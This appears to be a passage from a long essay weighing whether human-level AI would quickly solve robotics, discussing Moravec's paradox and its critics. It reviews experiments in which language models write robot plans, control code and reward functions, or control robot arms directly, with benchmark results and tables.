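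Moravec's company Seegrid had sold its first dozen factory vehicles by late 2007, and they followed routes that a person had first guided them along. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by then, but he described the popular Roomba as moving at random and getting trapped in clutter. In the 2026 interview he said that his latest vacuum robot was the first to live up to his hopes from the 1980s. The universal robot is at least 16 years late. A Fortune headline from February 2026 describes a $20,000 humanoid that can unload a dishwasher and water plants "but it still needs help".

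Computing power can't have been the only thing robots lacked. Moravec thought 10,000 million instructions per second, about the brainpower of a guppy by his estimate, would be enough to guide utility robots reliably through unfamiliar places. Ordinary desktop computers had passed that speed by 2008. He also said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked particular human or animal skills after computers had matched the whole brain. Computers have now roughly matched it, and robots still lack human dexterity.

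It is too early to judge Moravec's longer-term forecasts. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040, and in a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University he predicted that by then robots would do every job at least as well as people. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, reports that Moravec now thinks progress is faster than he expected.

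He was also wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected four generations of robots, the first with the spatial sense of a lizard, the second with the adaptability of a mouse, the third with the imagination of a monkey and the fourth with human reasoning. Robot scientists would come last and would discover most of what science knew in 2050. On that schedule, robots would already be physically skilled by the time they could do research, so nobody would need to ask whether artificial researchers could solve robotics. Instead, developers used text to train models that could write, program and reason well before robots could tidy a room.

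### The paradox as an argument against the claim

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Evolution refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for perhaps 100,000.
2. The longer evolution has refined a skill, the harder it is to build a machine that has it.
3. So a machine with human physical skill is harder to build than a machine with human research ability.
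4. An AI that only matches the best human researchers will not quickly build something that was harder to build than itself.
5. So AGI will not quickly solve robotics.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because having a skill and being able to engineer it are different abilities. Engineers regularly build machines that do things the engineers can't. The people who programmed Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that nobody could work out in their head. Conversely, toddlers can recognise dogs without being able to write a program that does. Designing a robot controller calls mostly for mathematics, programming and well-chosen experiments. If an AI fumbles with a robot arm, that is evidence against the operation route, but it is very weak evidence about whether the same AI could invent a better way to train the arm.

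It also doesn't matter which machine was harder to build. Engineers use computers to lay out chips that nobody could lay out by hand, without asking whether the computer or the new chip is the greater achievement.

A better version of premise 4 relies on the track record. Human researchers have been trying to build useful general-purpose robots since the 1950s. An AI that merely equalled them would need some further advantage to finish within a few years, and the obvious ones are speed and numbers. A million fast copies would help a lot if human roboticists were short of ideas, but less if they were waiting for robots to finish their trials. So the argument depends on why physical skill has been hard to engineer, and evolution is only one possible explanation.

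### Four explanations of the same pattern

Erdil, a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI, defends a modified evolutionary explanation. He argues that a skill is hard for computers to match when it is old and also mattered so much for survival and reproduction that natural selection kept improving it. Vision and movement meet both conditions. He says age alone isn't enough because basic communication is old too, and computers are far better at it than we are.

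He also corrects Moravec's claim that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience. By Erdil's count, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the connections in a brain hold roughly 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to store the skills, so evolution must have produced a brain design that is good at learning them within one lifetime. He estimates that a brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years or so (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ a second for a billion seconds). By 2024 the leading AI systems were using more computation than that and far more data, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks.

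On this account, an AI that is excellent at mathematics and code could still be clumsy. But roboticists would be missing a learning algorithm compact enough to fit in a genome, and such an AI should be good at searching for algorithms. Moravec's explanation, once corrected, is therefore a weaker objection to the invention route than it first appears.

A simpler explanation is that people have recorded a lot of their reasoning and very little of their movement. Programmers have put vast amounts of code online, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a shoelace. One reader of Narayanan's essay similarly said that machine learning has an easier time with video-game tournaments than with football because software gives access to every variable. If missing data is the cause, no amount of improvement at mathematics will make an AI good with a screwdriver. Somebody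 has to make the recordings, or the AI has to invent methods that need far fewer of them.

Feedback is also much harder to get in the physical world, as Ted Sanders pointed out when he contrasted driving with Go. A robot's attempt to plug in a cable takes real time and may bend the plug. In the Foresight Institute exchange, Tim Tyler said building robots is difficult because of the "long build-test cycle". Narayanan suggests that the same problem may limit AI in law, since it can't get instant, accurate grades on millions of legal arguments. If feedback is the obstacle, an AI that excels at mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, should advance quickly on robot skills that can be simulated accurately and slowly on those that can't. It might also be a worse robotics researcher than its proofs suggest, because a proof checker can't evaluate a gripper design.

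Finally, physical work leaves little room for error, because a robot can't undo breaking a plate the way a mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and publish the hundredth. Moravec found that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. He concluded that robots had to run for at least six months without trouble. A robot that handles 200 objects a day would handle about 36,000 in that time, so even a 99.9% success rate would mean about 36 failures.

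If this is the main obstacle, a very capable AI should produce impressive demonstrations early and dependable products much later. Engineers fix the most common failure, discover a rarer one, and fix that. An AI could probably diagnose each fault faster, but rare faults only show up after many hours of operation, so the number of robots running would matter as much as the quality of the researcher. Self-driving cars have followed this pattern. In 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the time. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that people were only now starting to notice such cars.

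The history of computer vision helps distinguish between the four explanations. Seeing is about as old as moving, and it used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind this had existed since the 1980s, but researchers had yet to run them on graphics chips. The explanation based on evolutionary age implied that recognition would be hard. The other explanations fit the breakthrough better, because the internet was full of photographs, a computer could score each answer instantly, and mislabelling a photo harmed nobody. Driving also depends on vision but allows far fewer mistakes, and it took much longer to automate.

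These two cases suggest that how long ago a skill evolved matters less than whether there are recordings to learn from, whether there are easy ways to practise and whether mistakes are tolerable, though two cases can't settle the matter and recognising an object is not the same as picking it up. General-purpose models' gains in direct control since September 2026 also make it harder to treat evolutionary age as a barrier.

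### Critics and defenders

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and see whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. The result would depend on which tasks went into the sample. Some tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, and others are, as far as anyone knows, hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they remember the tasks on which people and machines differ, and this selection creates the apparent pattern.

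*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* attributes the paradox to our tendency to forget results that match our expectations. On this view, human and machine difficulty are poorly correlated rather than opposite, so a task that is easy for people might be either easy or hard for a computer.

One commenter on that post offered a better explanation for why the contrast looks so sharp. Suppose each kind of problem has its own scale of difficulty, covering many powers of ten, and people occupy a narrow band on each. Our band is near the top for visual recognition and near the bottom for manipulating symbols, where we can easily keep track of three items but struggle with 30. A computer that improved steadily on both scales would pass us at symbols long before it reached us at vision. Within either scale, harder problems can still be harder for both people and computers.

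These criticisms weaken the popular slogan more than they weaken Moravec's original statement, which was only about perception and mobility. Roboticists did fail for decades to match a toddler, and that is true however tasks are sampled. But decades of failure don't prove that a problem will stay unsolved, as computer vision showed. Narayanan warns that the paradox gives "false comfort" about robots, since a breakthrough could come tomorrow. He is just as doubtful that reasoning is easy for computers. Moravec's evidence for that included programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a tiny, fully specified world, and Narayanan argues that such programs break down in open-ended settings such as law or scientific research. If he is right, nobody has shown that physical skill is harder to engineer than research. This matters less to the claim than it seems, because the claim assumes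 an AI that is already as good as the best researchers.

Moravec, now retired, has not withdrawn his forecasts. "We're broadly on track", he said in the 2026 interview, in 虎嗅网's Chinese translation. But he admitted that neural networks had surprised him. He had expected engineers to build an advanced AI's abilities module by module, and had thought that imitating the brain's wiring without understanding it was like a cargo cult building bamboo control towers. Gwern's questions for him include whether models that reason well but are physically incompetent confirm his views or refute them. They seem to do some of both. The paradox predicts their clumsiness, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile with his belief that abstract thought only works when built on older physical skills, unless text can somehow substitute for those skills.

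Erdil uses the paradox to predict which tasks AI will take over first. He thinks people wrongly assume a skill is easy when everyone is about equally good at it. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. So he treats a large gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, as a sign that AI will take over a task early, though he admits that this doesn't always work. His early candidates include the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and music, and much of senior management. He expects AI to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

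This forecast is about the order in which work will be automated, and people who think AGI will solve robotics mostly agree that research will come before physical work. They disagree with the sceptics about how long the gap will be. Erdil's argument doesn't settle that, since it is as consistent with two years between automating mathematics and automating plumbing as it is with thirty.

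## Experiments with language models that write robot plans, control code and reward functions

An AI that is clumsy with a robot arm can still be useful in robotics, because much of the work of getting a robot to do a task is writing. Somebody has to break the instruction into steps, program the movements, and write a reward function if the robot will learn by practice. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers gave each of these jobs to language models that were much weaker than today's. Plans and programs matter mainly for the operation route, while reward functions are a small part of the invention route.

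### Plans

In 2022, language models could give sensible household advice that a robot couldn't follow. For example, a model told about a spilled drink might recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that couldn't use one. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with SayCan, a system they ran on a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen.

The robot had already learned a set of short skills, each with a label such as "pick up the sponge". At every step the language model estimated how likely each label was to be the right next step for the instruction. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, used the camera image to estimate whether the robot would succeed at that skill from its current position. The robot then carried out the skill with the highest product:

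score = P(the skill is useful) × P(the skill will succeed from here)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a spill "pick up the sponge" has a 0.5 probability of being useful but only a 0.1 probability of succeeding, because no sponge is in view. Multiplying these gives a score of 0.05. "Find a sponge" has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, so it scores 0.27 and the robot chooses it. SayCan added each chosen skill to the plan and repeated the calculation until the model picked "done".

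Ahn and colleagues gave a robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the attempts successful. When the system ignored feasibility and chose actions only by usefulness, correct plans fell to 67%. In a real kitchen, the full system's plans were correct 81% of the time and its attempts succeeded 60% of the time.

Replacing an older language model with a better one raised the robot's success rate from 61% to 74%, with no change to the robot itself. This is early evidence for the claim that human-level AI would quickly solve robotics, because progress in language carried over to physical work. But better planning can't make up for a skill that the robot performs badly. On 21 requests that involved a drawer, every plan was correct, yet the robot completed only a third of the requests.

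### Programs

SayCan could only choose from its list of skills, so moving a can "a bit to the right" would have needed a skill for that exact movement. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the model write a short Python program instead. The prompt showed a few commands with matching code and named the functions available, such as one that returned an object's position. For the can, the model wrote a loop that moved the gripper until it was around the can, followed by code to close the gripper, read its position, move it ten centimetres sideways and open it.

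In simulated tests with unfamiliar instructions and objects, these programs completed 80% of tasks with several steps and 62% of tasks that needed spatial reasoning, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, without any new demonstrations. A policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations scored about zero on both. On familiar spatial tasks, the trained policy did better, completing 97% compared with the programs' 89%.

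They also depended on functions that people had supplied, including one that picked up an object and put it on another, which is the hard part for robots. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that the programs could do only what the available functions allowed. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, still treats the link between code and physics as the central bottleneck four years after *Code as Policies*. Code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and uncertain and depend on contact and calibration.

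### Reward functions

A robot can learn a new movement from a good reward function, but people find good reward functions hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

Suppose a four-legged robot with 12 motors should walk at two metres per second. An invented reward function for it might be:

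```
def reward(speed, body_height, torques):
    pace    = -abs(speed - 2.0)
    upright = 1.0 if body_height > 0.25 else 0.0
    effort  = -0.0001 * sum(t**2 for t in torques)
    return pace + upright + effort
```

The first term penalises any gap between the actual speed and the target. The second adds 1 for keeping the body off the ground, and the third penalises turning force in the motors. A smooth gait at 1.9 metres per second, with 10 newton metres at each motor, scores −0.1 + 1 − 0.12 = 0.78. A violent gait that matches the target speed exactly, with 25 newton metres at each motor, scores 0 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

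If the programmer forgets the effort term, the violent gait scores 1.0 and the smooth gait 0.9. The learning algorithm will tend to find the violent gait, since nothing penalizes it and simulated gears don't break. Making the effort term a hundred times larger also fails. The smooth gait would then score about −11, while standing still with 3 newton metres at each motor would score about −2, so the robot would learn not to walk.

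Eureka automated the trial and error with GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the robot can sense and do, such as joint angles and fingertip positions.
2. It wrote 16 candidate reward functions. Some crashed, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. The system trained a policy with each working candidate and scored the policy on a fixed measure of success at the task.
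4. It sent GPT-4 statistics on the best candidate, including how each term of the reward had changed during training.
5. GPT-4 revised that candidate into 16 new ones, and the loop repeated, for five rounds in all.

In one example, where a robot hand had to turn an object, the revisions changed a constant, replaced a raw distance with a capped exponential and added a penalty for spinning too fast. The researchers ran the whole search five times for each task, producing 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidates per task.

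Across 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Active researchers who had designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit those rewards. But each human reward was compared with the best result from a large automated search. On the nine tasks where Ma and colleagues tested it, giving GPT-4 only the overall score, without the detailed statistics, cut performance by 28.6%.

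We would expect this pattern if getting feedback is the hard part of robotics. GPT-4 wasn't great at robotics, but a simulator could grade hundreds of its attempts at no physical risk. Eureka also used staged training to get a simulated hand to spin a pen, which nobody had managed before.

When Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024, *DrEureka*) ran an ordinary Eureka policy on a real robot dog, however, the dog's average speed was zero. They explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors, much as in the violent gait described above.

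DrEureka added three steps. It first prompted GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward. It then varied the simulator's physics parameters, such as friction or motor strength, one at a time to find the range in which the policy still worked. Finally, GPT-4 chose which parameters to randomise during retraining, and how widely, so that the policy would not depend on one exact version of the physics.

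| Set-up | Average speed of the real robot dog (target 2 m/s) |
|---|---|
| Eureka | 0 m/s |
| Human-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 m/s |
| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 m/s |
| DrEureka, best policy | 1.83 m/s |
| DrEureka without the measured ranges | 0.09 m/s |

In the last row, GPT-4 had only its general knowledge of physics and no measurements, and 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers recorded them as zero. With the measurements, the method also worked on a new task, walking on a yoga ball. The dog stayed on for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory and for more than four minutes outdoors, although the simulator could not model the ball's bounce accurately.

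DrEureka was a real but narrow example of AI improving robot control. Both of its robots cost less than $10,000 and came with simulators that other researchers had already tested against the real machine. It also couldn't predict which of its 16 policies would work best, so people had to try all of them on the robot. In newer systems such as ENPIRE, AI agents do that physical testing too.

### Who supplies the building blocks

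By 2026 models wrote far better code, and researchers could ask how much of earlier models' success had come from the functions people gave them. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, the newest from late 2025, on seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg. At the easiest level, the models could call ready-made functions that returned an object's exact position. At the hardest level, they had no examples to copy and had to combine image-recognition software, geometry and a solver that calculates which joint angles put the hand at a given point.

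Average success fell as the help was removed. Programs that people had written with the same functions succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that with one attempt at the hardest level. The comparison favored the human programmers, who had at least two years' experience and could debug until their code worked.

More attempts closed much of the gap. Most models improved once they could read error messages and try again. They did worse when they were also given camera images than with error messages alone, but a written description of what had changed in the scene helped. Fu and colleagues combined this feedback with parallel attempts and a library of nine functions extracted from the models' own successful programs. The resulting system, using only low-level functions, matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. So models can replace some of the human-designed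 building blocks with their own code and more computation.

It still failed most of the time on 30 other tasks, with objects swapped around or instructions changed. Its average success rate ranged from 12% to 26% depending on the test, while that of the best of three VLAs ranged from 0% to 38%. Fu and colleagues describe robot programs as brittle in tasks that need continuous adjustment during contact, such as pouring and insertion.

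In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (September 2026), Ge, Zhou and colleagues had a programming agent create the building blocks from the start. It wrote reusable tools, ran and corrected them, and kept only versions that passed validation. One tool covered a whole pick-and-place movement, from approach to retreat. A second agent looked at the scene, called a tool, checked the result and decided what to do next.

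With four different models in the second role, this arrangement succeeded in 53% of episodes on five simulated tasks, compared with 18% when the same models chose each movement themselves. A good part of the difference comes from the block-swapping task, which the agents solved in 19 of 20 episodes with tools and never without them. The tools for that task contained much of the procedure. Excluding it, the success rates were 42.5% with tools and 22.5% without.

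Good tools were not enough either. Two of the models succeeded in 56% of episodes when they made a new decision after each call, but in only 24% when they wrote a complete program in advance using the same tools. An agent that looks again after each call can respond to mishaps that the writer of a program might not have anticipated, such as a block landing in the wrong place.

A researcher still had to steer the programming agent through seven revisions of the pick-and-place tool until it could handle cloth. In the main simulated test, the models then folded clothes in only 3 of 20 episodes, while a person using the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5. The models did worse mainly because they chose poor places to pinch the fabric. On a physical two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra folded clothes with these tools in 8 of 10 trials and served hot dogs in 10 of 10. Ge and colleagues did not measure the time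 spent writing and steering the tools, so their results can't show how much human labour the method saves.

In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) ran a small open-weight model on a single workstation and had it write code for a real robot arm. They wrote instructions for one version of each of three toy games, such as stacking two blue cups, and then changed the colours, sizes, shapes or goal. The model succeeded in 30 of 45 trials, which took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes. When it repeated a task with the objects moved, it needed about half the time.

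Talwar and colleagues point out that the models of 2022 were weak programmers and that *Code as Policies* did not let them debug their code. Talwar and colleagues' own system still used human-written software for the fastest reactions. This software lowered the gripper in small steps and stopped it on contact, because waiting for the model at each step would have taken too long.

### Project Fetch

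In these experiments, somebody had already connected the robot to a computer, which can be a surprisingly large part of the work. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) included that step. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, randomly divided eight of its staff into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots, and only one team could use Claude.

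The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information online, rejected the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. However, the other team was faster at writing a program to drive the dog and at tracking where the dog had been.

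The team using Claude still made ordinary mistakes. It told the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog. It also trained its detector to find green balls, then had to use it on green artificial grass. Neither team managed a fully autonomous fetch. The experiment, with two teams and one day, was too small to estimate precisely how much Claude helped.

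In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task.

| | Time for the four tasks both teams had completed | Lines of code in the whole experiment |
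|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so this is good evidence that general progress in AI carries over to operating existing machines. But the people in the comparison were novices, and an experienced roboticist would presumably have connected to the sensors much faster.

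Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot dog behind the ball and line it up to knock the ball home, but it controlled the pushes poorly. Fetching needs a closed loop, in which the robot pushes the ball, observes where it went, compares that with what it intended, and adjusts the next push. People with a handheld controller learned to do this after some mistakes. A beach ball is light, and a push slightly off centre sends it sideways, so each error changes which push is needed next. When a program fails to connect to a camera, by contrast, nothing in the room moves, so the model can read the error and try again under the same conditions.

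The robot was physically capable of the task. People had steered the same kind of robot dog to push the ball back, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched it autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely write such a program too, with more time and better supporting software.

None of the tasks required a new low-level control policy, since the robot dog came able to walk. Anthropic also tests in simulation whether Claude can train a model to control a four-legged robot, and in 2025 it reported that Claude could not yet do this autonomously.

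## Experiments with general-purpose models that control robots directly

Claude could not fetch the beach ball in Project Fetch because each push depended on where the previous one had sent the ball. In direct control, a general-purpose model chooses every movement itself, and every choice depends on the result of the previous one in the same way. Experiments with direct control are the closest existing test of whether general ability carries over to physical control, because they use the same models that people use for programming and office work.

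As recently as July 2026, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the following week one of its robotics staff gave the model a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) calls the results after five attempts astonishingly good. Researchers soon began measuring the model's performance on more ordinary tasks.

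### The control loop

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in October with GPT-GEAR, a fairly simple harness, meaning the software that gives a model its images and tools and carries out its commands. The loop works like this:

1. The model receives the instruction, the camera images and the robot's state, including the position of its gripper.
2. It outputs a displacement in metres, a rotation, and how far open the gripper should be.
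3. Conventional software works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there, rejects impossible commands and moves the arm.
4. The model receives new images and the remaining distance to the target, and chooses its next movement.
5. When it judges the task complete, it asks the harness to check. If the check fails, it carries on until it runs out of steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.30), in metres, and the model wants it 5 cm further forward, 2 cm to the left and 8 cm lower. The software then aims for

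(0.40, 0.10, 0.30) + (0.05, 0.02, −0.08) = (0.45, 0.12, 0.22).

If the fingers instead stop a centimetre short, at a height of 0.23, they have probably hit something, and the model can back off and approach from the side. By default the arm moves at most 10 cm before the model gets new images.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces similar commands, but it has learned to do so from recorded demonstrations. RT-2, Google's first VLA, learned from 130,000 of them. A VLA is usually fast and does best on robots and tasks that resemble those in its recordings. GPT-6 Astra takes many seconds to choose each movement. It had no training on demonstrations for these tests, so it had to work out from general knowledge how to approach a mug in a microwave. However, it can keep a whole episode in its prompt and immediately use a written hint or a video.

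Even in experiments on direct control, the model rarely commands the robot's joints itself. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on 20 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded 43% of the time when it could use code to convert gripper positions into joint angles, but only 20% when it had to produce the angles itself. They infer that its success depends mainly on judging where things are in space. When asked to estimate objects' positions, it was off by an average of 9 cm at the best ordinary settings, close to the 11 cm by which the gripper missed in failed grasps. So these experiments test spatial judgement and error correction more than fine motor skill, much of which ordinary control software still handles.

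### GPT-6 Astra's scores

One of the highest scores comes from RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that require memory. In one task, the robot has to find a cube after containers have covered it and swapped places. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 episodes of each task. The model succeeded in 737 of the 800 episodes (92.1%) with no training on RoboMME. The best entry on the public leaderboard, a policy trained on RoboMME demonstrations, had scored 60.8%.

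The 18 human participants scored 90.5% by picking skills from a list, which software with access to the simulator's exact object positions then carried out. Their score therefore measures memory and judgement rather than dexterity, and nobody measured how well people would steer the gripper. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% with the same interface, and 92.3% after Jedlicki and colleagues gave it more frequent images on five tasks and corrected a misleading prompt on a sixth. With these changes, the model was about as good as people at deciding what to do.

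The 92.1% score also reflects tuning on the test itself. In an earlier full run, the model failed all 50 episodes of one task because the camera faced the robot and the model judged left and right from the mirrored image. The task's instructions did not specify whose left was meant. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining this, success on that task rose to 98%. Based on their counts, the earlier run's overall score was about 87%.

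Two tasks caused 46 of the 63 failures. In one, the model pushed a cube and marked the task as finished with its gripper still closed, but the benchmark required an open gripper at the end. In the other, a cube slid back and forth and the robot had to press a button to stop it on a target. The model touched the button by accident in 12 episodes and pressed it too late in 11, even though the simulator paused while the model computed its next move.

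Zhou and colleagues got a much wider range of scores from the same model. It succeeded in 76.0% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 simulated tasks for two arms, and in 26.92% on RoboDojo, whose 42 simulated tasks include fastening screws and plugging in a charger. Both scores were higher than any trained policy's in the comparison. The model's prompt included demonstrations of the tasks as video frames, written steps and recorded movements.

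They then designed 36 scenes with simple instructions and awkward geometry, such as carrying a long bar through a narrow opening or standing a book in a tight slot. GPT-6 Astra completed 4 of the 36 without demonstrations. It succeeded in 10 of 25 trials on a physical two-armed robot, again without demonstrations. It put a block in its place in all five attempts, but never grasped a mango that was too long for the gripper in one direction and had a peach beside it.

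*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful comparison with trained policies, because it gave GPT-6 Astra and the policies the same cameras and the same readings from the robot. EBench has 26 simulated household, shop and factory tasks for a two-armed robot on wheels. GPT-6 Astra, given a description of one demonstration per task, succeeded in 46.7% of episodes, which would put it third among the eight trained policies. It did best on short tasks, at 73.2%, and succeeded in only 11.3% of episodes on tasks that needed high precision.

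| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Demonstrations in the prompt | Success | Best trained policy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, memory tasks | Only where the task itself shows one | 92.1% | 60.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, two arms | Yes | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| EBench, two arms on wheels | One, described in words and pictures | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| RoboDojo, varied and difficult tasks | Yes | 26.9% | 19.3% |
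| RoboCasa GR1, humanoid with fingered hands | Yes | 19.0% | 60.5% |
| 36 scenes with awkward geometry | No | 11.1% | Not tested |
| The same 36 scenes | Yes | 50.0% | Not tested |
| Physical two-armed robot, 25 trials | No | 40% | Not tested |
| The same robot, 25 trials | One | 80% | Not tested |

### Why one model can score both 92% and 11%

Success rates vary mostly with what the tasks require. When Zhou and colleagues grouped 164 simulated tasks by their requirements, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of trials that depended on understanding an instruction, such as choosing the symbol that completes an equation. It succeeded in 36% of those that required precision and 33% of those with a long series of steps. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese account of the first demonstrations, reports that in an early test on a physical arm, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times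 out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice out of 20. The puzzle piece had to be placed more precisely, because the block could be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl.

The model also has trouble anticipating how one movement will restrict the next. In a simulated kitchen, it opened a drawer as instructed, but the open drawer blocked its way to the bowl it was supposed to put inside. On the physical robot, it gripped a block correctly, then turned its wrist to the joint's limit and couldn't finish the insertion. While rearranging fruit and vegetables, it knocked over the shelf. People rarely plan such things consciously, and few would write them down, so text may be a poor source for learning them.

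A demonstration helps a great deal. One example of a similar task raised the physical robot's successes from 10 of 25 trials to 20 of 25, and the model adapted the movements to the new scene instead of replaying them. In one trial it poured two objects out of a cup at once, which nobody had shown it. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with a video of a person doing the task and no robot data. The model's success at picking up a towel rose from none of three attempts to two of three, as did its success at picking up a notebook.

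These trials bear on the disagreement between Christiano and Sanders about how much practice an AI would need to learn a physical skill. In them, a model learned a manageable skill from one example, without retraining. But the samples are tiny and the skills are short, so the trials support Christiano's view more for short tasks like grasping a mango than for tasks like operating a crane.

The harness matters almost as much as the task. Starting with a set-up designed for a VLA, Wu and colleagues changed one element at a time and kept whatever worked:

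| Harness for GPT-6 Astra | Success on 20 simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Original set-up | 43.3% |
| New images after 8 control steps instead of 15 | 58.3% |
| More reasoning before each movement | 65.0% |
| Sharper images | 83.3% |
| Option of sending several movements at once | 90.0% |

By contrast, removing the camera on the robot's wrist cut success from 65% to 30%. The form of the information matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on tasks that depend on contact, success rose from 14% to 30% when the model received pictures from a touch sensor, and to 50% when it received the same forces as written numbers.

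A low score may therefore reflect the harness more than the model. On a larger set of 120 simulated tasks, Wu and colleagues' finished system reached 83.3%, compared with 57.1% for another team's system built on the same model. But people chose these settings by testing them on robot tasks, which is itself robotics work, so the model did not reach 90% unaided. On a physical arm, the tuned system succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, up from 7 with the original set-up. It succeeded in every trial of stacking blocks and packing fruit, but in only two of five trials of washing dishes, because it had to locate a small tap switch precisely.

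Harnesses also differ in what happens when a model wrongly concludes that it has finished the task. GPT-GEAR lets the model check and keep trying, whereas RoboMME counts announcing completion too early as a failure. Scores from different tests therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

Performance also varied with the robot's body. GPT-6 Astra often matched trained policies when using simple grippers, but it did far worse than them on the humanoid with fingered hands. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the many finger joints caused the gap, though they say their results can't prove it. Results with grippers may therefore not apply to the human-like hands that many people expect general-purpose robots to have.

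### The models of November 2026

General-purpose models have continued to improve since GPT-6 Astra. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, runs a test called Ember-0, in which physical two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6% and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI system had done in the test before. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Because the tasks stayed the same and the robots were real, this is some of the best evidence of rapid improvement.

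*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted ten new scenes with a different room, layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including credit for partial progress, and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

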